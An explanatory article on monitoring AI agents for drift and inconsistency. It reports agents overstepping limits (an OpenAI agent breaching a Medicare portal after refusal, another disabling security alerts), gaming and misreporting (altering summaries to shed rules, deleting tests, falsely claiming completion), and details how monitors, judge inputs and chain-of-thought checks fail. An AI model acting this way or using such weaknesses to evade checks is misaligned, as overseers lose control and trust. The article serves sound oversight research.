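# Monitoring AI agents for inconsistency and drift from their assigned tasks

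## What it means for an agent to drift or contradict itself

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. The agent reads the result of each step, chooses the next one, and may continue for hours. Monitoring it means checking its actions and messages, during the work or afterwards, for signs that it is no longer doing its assigned task or that its outputs contradict one another.

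In June 2026 an agent at OpenAI left its assigned task, and the incident led to an apology to Australia. The agent was an experimental internal model that OpenAI was training and evaluating. One question asked for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, which the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. It had trouble getting the figure, and while looking it found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the OpenAI statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands there, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

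Australian Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, and nobody noticed it for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found it only because it was reviewing old runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said that investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks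 Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), conceding that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It also claims that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. That may be true, but the company made this judgement about a run it had already studied, which is a much easier test than a run nobody has looked at. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Albanese announced plans in November for a regulator whose standards would require developers to notify the government rapidly of such incidents, which they can do only if they notice them.

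### What a monitor has to go on

The assigned task is what the user or operator asked for, including any limits they set on how the agent may do it. In the Medicare case, the task was to work out a spending figure from published statistics. The scope is the set of actions, data and systems that the assigned task authorises. It is often much narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. For example, an agent may be able to exploit a hole in a website without having permission to do so.

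The trajectory of a run is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands or requests it issued) and their results. A monitor reads the trajectory and flags suspected drift or inconsistency. It can be a fixed rule, such as an alert on every command that deletes a file, or a statistical test for unusual counts or patterns. It can also be a second language model, called a judge model, that is prompted to assess whether an action or output fits the task.

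People asked to approve each of an agent's steps may review them carefully only at first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The Medicare case suggests one pattern an automated monitor could look for. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a refusal followed by an attempt through another route as a red flag. The trajectory contains all the information needed to apply such a rule.

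The rule would also trigger often. OpenAI's review found that its agents had used third-party browsing and download services to collect aggregate statistics, some of them from the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. That material appears to have been public, and the agents obtained it without compromising any system, although they also tried and failed to get past access controls. An agent that hits a dead link and finds the same table elsewhere is doing its job. The description "tried another route" fits both that agent and the Medicare agent, but a useful monitor has to distinguish between them.

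### An invented example

Real incidents come with missing details and interested parties, so a small made-up case is easier to reason about. The following one is invented.

A wholesaler gives a bookkeeping agent 200 supplier invoices and access to its payments ledger. It tells the agent to match the invoices to payments, list the mismatches and change nothing, by which it means nothing in the invoices or the ledger. The agent can open the invoices, search the ledger and write one new document listing the mismatches. Because the wholesaler reused its human bookkeeper's login, the agent can also edit the ledger, although that is outside its scope. A normal run takes about 1,000 tool calls, or five per invoice.

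### Drift, inconsistency and plain error

An agent drifts when its actions or outputs depart from its assigned task, whether in one step or gradually over many. Suppose invoice 112 is for $4,180 and the ledger shows a payment of $4,810. The agent concludes that someone swapped two digits, corrects the ledger, and records the correction in its list. The correction may be right, but the agent has drifted because it was instructed to change nothing. It has not contradicted itself, since its reasoning, action and report all agree.

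The Medicare model fits this pattern. According to OpenAI, it went through technical information and source code while still trying to find "the information it was originally looking for". A monitor that checked only whether the agent was still pursuing the same goal would have found nothing wrong.

Inconsistency is a conflict between two outputs of an agent, between its outputs and the record, or between agents that received the same question. Suppose the bookkeeping agent never touches the ledger. Halfway through the run it notes that the firm has paid invoice 57 in full, but its final list includes invoice 57 among the unpaid ones. Every action was within scope, so the agent did not drift in its actions, but the two statements cannot both be true. A reader can see that without opening the invoice or knowing anything about the supplier. Consistency checks can therefore reveal that something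 is wrong when nobody has the right answer to compare with, though they don't reveal which statement to believe.

A plain error is a wrong result that involves neither drift nor inconsistency. Suppose invoices 88 and 89 come from the same supplier, each for $600, and the ledger shows a single $600 payment with no reference number. The agent assigns the payment to invoice 89 and lists 88 as unpaid, but the payment was for 88. The agent stayed on task, and its outputs agree with one another and with everything in the trajectory. Only someone with outside knowledge, in this case the supplier, can show that the answer is wrong. A monitor for drift and inconsistency will not detect this error, and it would be unfair to count that as a failure of the monitor.

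Drift and inconsistency can occur together. If the agent edits the ledger and then reports that it changed nothing, it has drifted and its report conflicts with the record. A reader would see both problems in the trajectory but neither in the final report alone.

Slow drift is harder to pinpoint. Arora described agents that gain access to more and more tools and systems while nobody reassesses whether the original task still requires them. "Nothing dramatic happens in any single moment," he told The Indian Express. The bookkeeping agent might open a supplier's contact file to check a name, then old correspondence to explain a late payment, then staff records to find out who entered it. Each step has some connection to the one before, but the staff records have very little to do with matching invoices.

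### Four reasons for a dangerous action

None of these definitions mentions motive. An edit to the ledger is off-task whatever led to it. The causes still matter, because they leave different traces, and Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. (Dangerous actions are only part of drift. An agent that wastes an hour improving the layout of its list has drifted harmlessly.)

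The first category on the list is overeager help, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to provide it, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The correction to invoice 112 belongs in this category. The Medicare breach does too, according to OpenAI's account of it, although OpenAI does not use the word "overeager". Anthropic considers overeager behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find. The action looks like ordinary problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised.

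An agent can also drift through an honest mistake about how far the effects of its action will spread. Anthropic's example is an agent that believes it is working on a test resource when other people share it. The bookkeeping agent might edit the real ledger, believing it has opened a practice copy. Unlike the error over invoices 88 and 89, this mistake counts as drift because it takes the agent outside the scope of its task.

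The third reason is prompt injection, in which someone diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it reads, such as a file or web page. In the invoice example, a supplier's document might contain an instruction for any software that reads it to change the supplier's bank details. The trajectory would then show a sudden action unrelated to the user's request.

The last case is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. That statement covers only what Anthropic had observed by the time of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier generation of its models. The lack of observed cases also helps explain why Anthropic tuned its monitor to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, since internal testing had supplied specific examples of both.

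Anthropic blocks the action whichever reason applies, so a monitor of actions can be useful without determining what happened inside the model. It still has to judge the action correctly, which monitors often fail to do.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can err by flagging an acceptable action or by missing an off-task one. In another invented example, the bookkeeping agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which ten edit the ledger and 990 are acceptable. The monitor catches eight of the edits but misses two made through a bulk import, which it does not classify as an edit. It also flags 20 harmless calls that save the list of mismatches, because it misclassifies them as writing to the ledger.

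| | Monitor flags the action | Monitor lets the action through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is off-task | 8 (caught) | 2 (missed) | 10 |
| Action is acceptable | 20 (false alarms) | 970 (correctly passed) | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags. Here it is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of off-task actions that the monitor fails to flag. Here it is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table.

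Precision is calculated down a column instead, as the share of flagged actions that are off-task. In this case it is 8 out of 28, or about 29%. Precision matters to whoever reviews the alarms, because about seven in ten here are false and waste their time. The base rate is the share of all monitored actions that are off-task, which is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and it falls when off-task actions become rarer, even if the monitor's two error rates stay the same.

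A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. This monitor had a false alarm rate of only 2% per action, yet it raised 20 false alarms in a single run. Counted per run, it might well raise a false alarm in nearly every run.

These distinctions affect what a reader can conclude from Anthropic's published results. The full version of its monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, so one more or one fewer miss would change the rate by almost two percentage points. These two rates are not enough to calculate the monitor's precision, because Anthropic chose the 52 cases for being bad, and their number doesn't show how often such actions occur in everyday use.

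The figures in the table also depend on someone sorting the actions into the right rows. That is easy when the instruction is "change nothing". It was harder in another case from Anthropic's log, where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora said. Here the user never specified which copies to delete, so it is unclear whether the agent drifted.

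## Stating the task and keeping a record to check against

On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI employee asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to write evaluation tasks from feedback that colleagues had posted on Slack, and told it not to send any messages about the task. The agent then disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team and gave that instruction as its reason, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. OpenAI says the agent interpreted a ban on Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. The company is also assessing whether its agents tend to evade monitoring, so the agent's stated reason may not be the whole explanation.

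A colleague would have known what the employee meant, but a monitor has only the words it receives. If its reference is "send no messages", an agent that silences the alerts has complied, and one that lets an alert go out has arguably broken a rule. A judge model might infer the intention correctly, but it would be filling in part of the task itself and could get it wrong, as the agent did. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly, but warns that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against them.

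### Turning a request into checkable parts

Most requests name a goal and leave the limits unsaid. To make a request checkable, the person setting the task writes down the goal, the permitted actions, the forbidden actions, and the conditions for stopping or asking. Written out in full, the wholesaler's request might look like this:

| Part | What the wholesaler writes | What a monitor can check |
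|---|---|---|
| Goal | Produce one document that marks each of the 200 invoices as matched or mismatched | The document exists and contains all 200 invoice numbers |
| Permitted | Open the invoices, search the ledger, create and save the document | Each tool call does one of these things and touches only these files |
| Forbidden | Change any invoice or ledger entry by any means, even to correct an obvious mistake | Invoices and ledger are identical before and after the run |
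| Stop or ask | Ask if two invoices fit one payment equally well, if a file will not open, or if the work seems to need an action not listed here | A question to the wholesaler comes before any further action on that invoice |

The ban applies to any change to an entry, whatever command makes it. Comparing the ledger before and after would have revealed the two bulk-import edits that the monitor in the earlier example missed. The words "even to correct an obvious mistake" make clear that the ban also applies to invoice 112.

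Under the last row, the plain error over invoices 88 and 89 also counts as drift. The $600 payment fitted both invoices equally well, so the agent should have asked, and the trajectory shows that it didn't. A fuller statement of the task can therefore make it possible to detect some errors that would otherwise be missed.

Rules also need a defined duration. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for an instruction that governs how an agent does a task and stays in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah and, from now on, to show a draft before sending anything. The goal is finished after one email, but the rule about drafts applies to every later one.

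*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each rule with its original wording, a test that software can run, where it applies, its priority over other rules, an expiry time and a version number. Recording priorities would have helped in the Slack case. The employee could hardly have been expected to exempt security alerts from "no messages", but OpenAI could have a higher-priority standing rule that no user's task authorises changes to monitoring.

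Some instructions are hard to write as rules. Li and colleagues concede that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule, and they would leave such instructions to human review. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) also point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that rules cover only what someone thought to declare.

### What to record, and what it costs

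The monitor also needs a record of what the agent did. For the bookkeeping run, that record should contain:

- the instructions, word for word, with the time of every later change
- each tool call with its full inputs, including calls that the system blocked
- the result of each call
- each delegation, meaning the exact text the agent sent to a subagent (an agent that receives part of the task) and the permissions that went with it
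- each summary the agent continued from, together with the text it replaced

The record needs the text from before and after each delegation or summary, because detecting a loss requires comparing the two. Hafez and colleagues could not test whether a message was dropped or shortened between components, because their logs held only one version instead of both what was sent and what was received.

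Final answers are a poor substitute for the full record. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems handling private information in healthcare, finance, law and business. Final outputs leaked protected information in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents leaked it in 68.8%. Filtering the final outputs cut their leak rate to 2.9% but left the rate for messages unchanged, so anyone who read only the final outputs would have thought the leaks had nearly stopped.

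Checking every recorded channel in that replay produced 19,916 log entries, about four per run. A bookkeeping run with 1,000 tool calls would produce far more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that a bank whose agents verify new clients would find it impractically expensive to store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. The data would also be scattered among companies that do not share it.

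They recommend logging in proportion to risk, and cite network security, where engineers may record one data packet in 1,000. That rate is enough to spot patterns in heavy traffic, but it would miss most rare actions. In the bookkeeping run, it would capture one call, with a 1% chance that the call was one of the ten ledger edits. It is better to keep a full record of every call that writes, deletes or sends something, and to store less about calls that only read.

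When an agent reads a file, the log might record the file's name, the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. An auditor could then confirm which version of an invoice the agent saw without the log holding another copy of the supplier's bank details. But if someone deletes the file, the hash can't be used to recover its contents. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy decisions of this kind (what to log, who may see it, how long to keep it) built into a shared log format from the start.

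Developers and users also need the record after an alarm. OpenAI's monitor checks actions after the agent takes them, so stopping a run does not undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI therefore tells developers to preserve the tool calls and application records and to have the user compare them with the intended work.

### Summaries that lose the rules

An agent can lose access to even a careful specification halfway through a run. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run approaches that limit, the surrounding software usually has a model summarise the earlier part, and the agent continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. For the rest of that session, the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, unless the agent finds it again in a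 saved file or someone repeats it.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's summary says that invoices 1 to 100 are done and that it should continue listing mismatches from 101. The summary is accurate and useful, but it omits the instruction to change nothing. When the agent reaches invoice 112 and corrects the ledger, its reasoning will show no sign of disobedience because the rule is no longer in its context. A judge model that reads only the agent's current context won't see the rule either.

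In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often this leads to violations. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to someone outside the company. Software then checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect. Across seven models, with 189 episodes per condition, no agent broke a rule while the full history was visible. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they were never given a rule, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

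Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of this difference came from how well each model wrote summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek broke it in only 13% when it worked from GLM's. Each pairing had just 15 episodes, but the gap is large.

Chen also had three judge models vote on whether the rule had survived in each of 81 summaries. It survived in 18 episodes, and none of them ended in a violation. Of the 63 episodes in which it did not survive, 40% ended in a violation. One judge marked every summary as missing the rule, so the rule counted as surviving only when the other two agreed that it had.

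Violations rose most for local rules, meaning those particular to an organisation, such as a spending limit. The increase was 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. "Change nothing in the ledger" is a local rule, since correcting swapped digits is normally good bookkeeping. However, the headline figure reflects Chen's use of very short summaries. The violation rate was 7% when the summary could run to 300 words and 28% when it had to fit in 15.

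Wang and colleagues ran a longer and more natural test. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which came at about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those, but in the other two the agent broke the rule even though the summary still included it. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

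They then planted 15 rules in long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% on average. That figure probably overstates the danger in ordinary use. Most of the summarising models were small, and the researchers made each conversation in one of the three test sets by joining about 128 separate chats. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first chat as out of date by the last. But in coding runs that had not been joined together, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 naturally occurring rules.

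In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compressed 20 instruction files written for real agents. They used Claude Code's compaction command, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and aimed to halve the length each time. 53% of the safety rules remained after one round and 10% after five. They truncated any output that exceeded the target length before scoring it, so some rules may have been lost to truncation rather than summarization.

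Telling a model to keep the rules does not ensure that it will. The prompt in that experiment included an instruction to keep every safety rule verbatim. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt of OpenAI's Codex coding agent, which also includes an instruction to include constraints and user preferences.

The most recent results are better on average but about as bad for prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

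They also gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The cheating they saw had started before the first compaction, so the omitted rules do not explain how it began.

The real sessions are the better guide for an agent like the bookkeeper, and they suggest that a prohibition has roughly a one in three chance of being lost at each summary. All four studies used models older than the one in the Slack case, and newer ones may summarise better. The loss can't be detected by checking whether the agent succeeds at its task. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted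 often enough to judge.

### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It reduced violations to zero in the main experiment and used about 47 tokens per rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and collect the rules from them. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents given it complied on 93% to 96% of two-option test questions.

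A monitor can use the same list to check each summary rule by rule. For the wholesaler, this means checking for a handful of lines a few times per run. The list has to be right, though, and rules phrased as facts are easy to miss. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini recognised every safety rule written as a command but only 62% of those written as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The wholesaler should therefore write "do not edit the ledger", because a model might read "the ledger is the auditor's copy" as background information.

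The summary is also the agent's own work, so it needs to be checked against a separate record. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models altered the summaries they would continue from, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An unreleased model did so to set aside its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this. GPT-5.6 Sol did so during training to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. OpenAI cautioned that such reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, but these cases are a reason to keep the original instructions and the text the summary replaced in a log that the agent cannot edit.

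### Delegation and the wider idea of constraint drift

Rules can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the bookkeeping agent splits the invoices among four subagents and tells each to "resolve the mismatches" in its batch. Each subagent has a goal and the shared login, but hasn't been told not to edit, and could easily take "resolve" to mean that it should.

Li and colleagues call this authority drift. It is one of their five forms of constraint drift, in which a rule stated at the start stops governing what agents do. Memory drift is the loss or distortion of a rule in stored context, as in the compaction studies. In information-flow drift, protected content passes into messages, memory or tool inputs. In accountability drift, the log shows an action but has no evidence of who authorised it. In utility-induced drift, an agent does better at its task by weakening a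 rule, for example by deleting a failing test and then reporting success.

These are mostly categories rather than measurements. The replay of 4,979 runs tested information flow and whether each decision could be traced in the log. It did not test delegation or measure how often subagents end up with more authority than the user gave. Authority drift is plausible and easy to illustrate, but the paper provides no evidence that it is common. To find out, researchers would need logs that hold the full text and permissions of every delegation. A monitor could also use those logs to compare each delegation with the assigned task at the handoff.

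### Room for initiative

With a tight specification, a monitor will also flag actions the user would have welcomed. Suppose the bookkeeping agent opens a supplier's contact file for one invoice in ten, to confirm that two spellings refer to the same firm. The file is not on the permitted list, so a strict monitor raises 20 alarms per run for checks the wholesaler would consider sensible.

Li and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they tested different filtering policies on their recorded runs. The strictest policy let no protected information through, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final outputs. A policy that distinguished between types of information kept everything permitted and let protected information through in 1.7% of cases. That policy depended on someone having already labelled every item as permitted or protected, which nobody has done for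 the bookkeeping agent's good ideas.

Clear rules don't necessarily make an agent overcautious. In Chen's tests, agents completed 99% of permitted requests when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when it was part of the ordinary conversation. These requests were clearly allowed, such as a purchase under the spending limit, so the result is little evidence of how agents act in unclear cases, where they might need to use initiative.

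Li and colleagues respond to the charge of rigidity by reserving strong checks for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. For the wholesaler, that would mean an alarm for any change to the ledger, a question before any other unlisted write, and only a log entry for an unlisted read. The contact file would then cause no alarms, and the wholesaler could add it to the permitted list after reviewing the log. The agent should not add it itself.

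The slow drift towards staff records described earlier consists only of reads, so this leniency means it would not trigger an alarm. To catch it, the wholesaler would have to list the staff records as forbidden beforehand or notice the reads in the log.

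## Choosing what the monitor reads

A full log usually contains more than a monitor needs, and some of it can make the monitor perform worse. Besides the agent's actions and messages, the log may include a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes.

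Suppose the bookkeeping agent edits the ledger for one of three reasons:

| Why it edits the ledger | Tool calls | Chain of thought | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to correct the swapped digits in invoice 112 | An edit to the ledger | A plan to fix an obvious mistake | Probably nothing useful, unless someone has trained a detector for this kind of edit |
| It has mistaken the real ledger for a practice copy | An edit to the ledger | The mistaken belief, if the agent writes it down | As above |
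| A supplier's file contains a planted instruction | An edit to the ledger | Perhaps a mention of the instruction | A change when the agent reads the file |

The tool call is the same in every row, and it is enough to show that the agent broke the instruction to change nothing. The other evidence helps the wholesaler work out why the agent broke it, and so what to fix.

### Leaving out the agent's commentary

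Anthropic chose among these inputs when it built the classifier that decides whether Claude Code may run a command without asking the user. The classifier is a judge model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software first removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and all tool results.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs on its collection of real overeager actions. When it added the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier detected fewer of these actions. When it supplied the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because its input no longer included the request. The company gave no figures for the versions it rejected, and the collection is so small that a few cases could have decided the ranking.

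The agent's prose can mislead a judge model because the agent often uses it to argue for its action. Anthropic's example is an agent that writes "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". A judge that reads only the user's messages will not find that approval, but one that also reads the agent's sentence may accept it as evidence. The agent can also mislead the judge without lying. If the bookkeeping agent writes that the wholesaler would obviously want invoice 112 corrected, it is repeating the misreading that led to the edit, and the judge may adopt it too.

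Anthropic also suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge. It added the prose and the tool results at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the monitor worse. Text alone can mislead a monitor, though. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, mentions a small number of training runs in which an agent's final response fooled the monitors. The response seemed to have been written to impress the model grading the agent's work.

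Another reason Anthropic left out tool results is that planted instructions usually arrive through them. A classifier that never reads the supplier's file can't follow an instruction in it. The classifier also rarely needs the file, since sending passwords to an outside address is off-task whatever prompted it.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't tell where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. This would be a bigger problem for the bookkeeping agent. The list of mismatches shows invoice 57 as unpaid, and the evidence against that is in the result of an earlier ledger search. Anthropic's choice of inputs therefore suits a check on whether an action is within scope, but a check for inconsistency needs the tool results.

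### What the chain of thought adds

Actions show what an agent did, but often not whether it knew it was exceeding its task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, on simulated security work with a limited scope. Astra completed a simulated attack on third parties outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In its reasoning, Astra often acknowledged the scope before going ahead anyway. A monitor reading only the actions would have seen the attack but could have taken it for an honest mistake about what the task allowed.

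Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so an agent that reasons openly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. Under this definition, the chain of thought doesn't have to describe the model's internal computation faithfully, as long as it contains enough information to make the prediction.

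In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). The frontier models they tested scored highly on both. Repeating these ratings is an easy way to notice that reasoning is becoming harder to read, but the researchers say it does not replace tests on models that are deliberately evasive.

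### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's score multiplies the share of target cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly passes. The bookkeeping monitor described earlier caught 8 of 10 ledger edits and passed 970 of 990 acceptable actions, so it would score 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score does not depend on the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. However, it does not measure precision, which does depend on the base rate and was only 29% in the bookkeeping example.

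Scoring a monitor requires knowing the right answer, which is hard when the question is why a model did something. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test.

The first method changes one thing in the prompt and looks for a change in behaviour. Suppose a model guesses at random on a question with four options, so it picks D 25% of the time. After the researchers add a hint that the answer is D, it picks D 85% of the time. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint. This standard is lenient because if the model actually follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, a monitor could get full marks while missing a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

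The second kind uses math and physics problems with only a few known solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning. The third kind uses cases where the outcome reveals what happened. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the agent's code passes all the tests, the agent must have cheated.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor with three different inputs. It had middling scores when it saw only tool calls, tool results and final answers, did significantly better when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally did best when it saw everything. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

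This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that more text made its classifier worse, but the two companies' tests differed. Many of OpenAI's concerned sabotage, cheating or hidden influences, where the reasoning may contain a plan or motive that the actions don't show. Overeager agents have no such plan. Anthropic also tested the agent's messages and tool results, which differ from a chain of thought. A developer could sensibly use both approaches, with one monitor judging actions without the agent's commentary and another reading its reasoning. Anthropic calls the two complementary.

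The OpenAI results have some weaknesses. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may find the reasoning of other OpenAI models easier to interpret. Many scores in the outcome tests were low because of false alarms, and the researchers had not adjusted the monitors to ordinary traffic. One of the first-type tests also gave misleading results when the change to the prompt barely affected behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a filter to make such tests less sensitive to noise.

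Another type of misbehaviour sometimes didn't show in the agents' reasoning at all. In tasks with missing information or broken tools, some agents claimed to have finished when they had not. Making a false claim takes very little reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no sign of it. But the record still contains the failed tool calls, which a monitor can compare with the claim.

Reading the reasoning also costs money, since the monitor has to process more text. Guan and colleagues found that developers could make an agent easier to monitor, without reducing its ability, by replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. However, this took more computation in total.

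### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Guan and colleagues later found that monitorability did not materially decline over two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, although it dipped midway through the second.

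Astra's results are much less encouraging. Its model card reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and with incentives to evade monitoring. The decrease appeared under ordinary conditions too, so the incentives don't fully explain it.

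OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning text when told to. One test asks it to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is good for monitoring because it suggests the model can't easily disguise its reasoning. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

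Six months later, Astra managed it 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Financial Express reports these figures from a test set of more than 13,000 tasks, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Shorter reasoning is easier for models to control, so the March figure is not directly comparable. But all three models took the same test, and Astra scored far higher than its two predecessors.

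A model that can control its reasoning will not necessarily do so to avoid a monitor. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Astra also triggered about half as many of the more serious flags as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a monitor that relies on reasoning will raise fewer flags if the reasoning becomes less informative, even if behaviour stays the same. To rule that out, OpenAI would need evidence of good behaviour that doesn't depend on the chain of thought. A model may also act without stating its reasons.

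The cause of the decline is unclear. One possible cause is Astra's architecture, in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the original report of this design had caused undue alarm.

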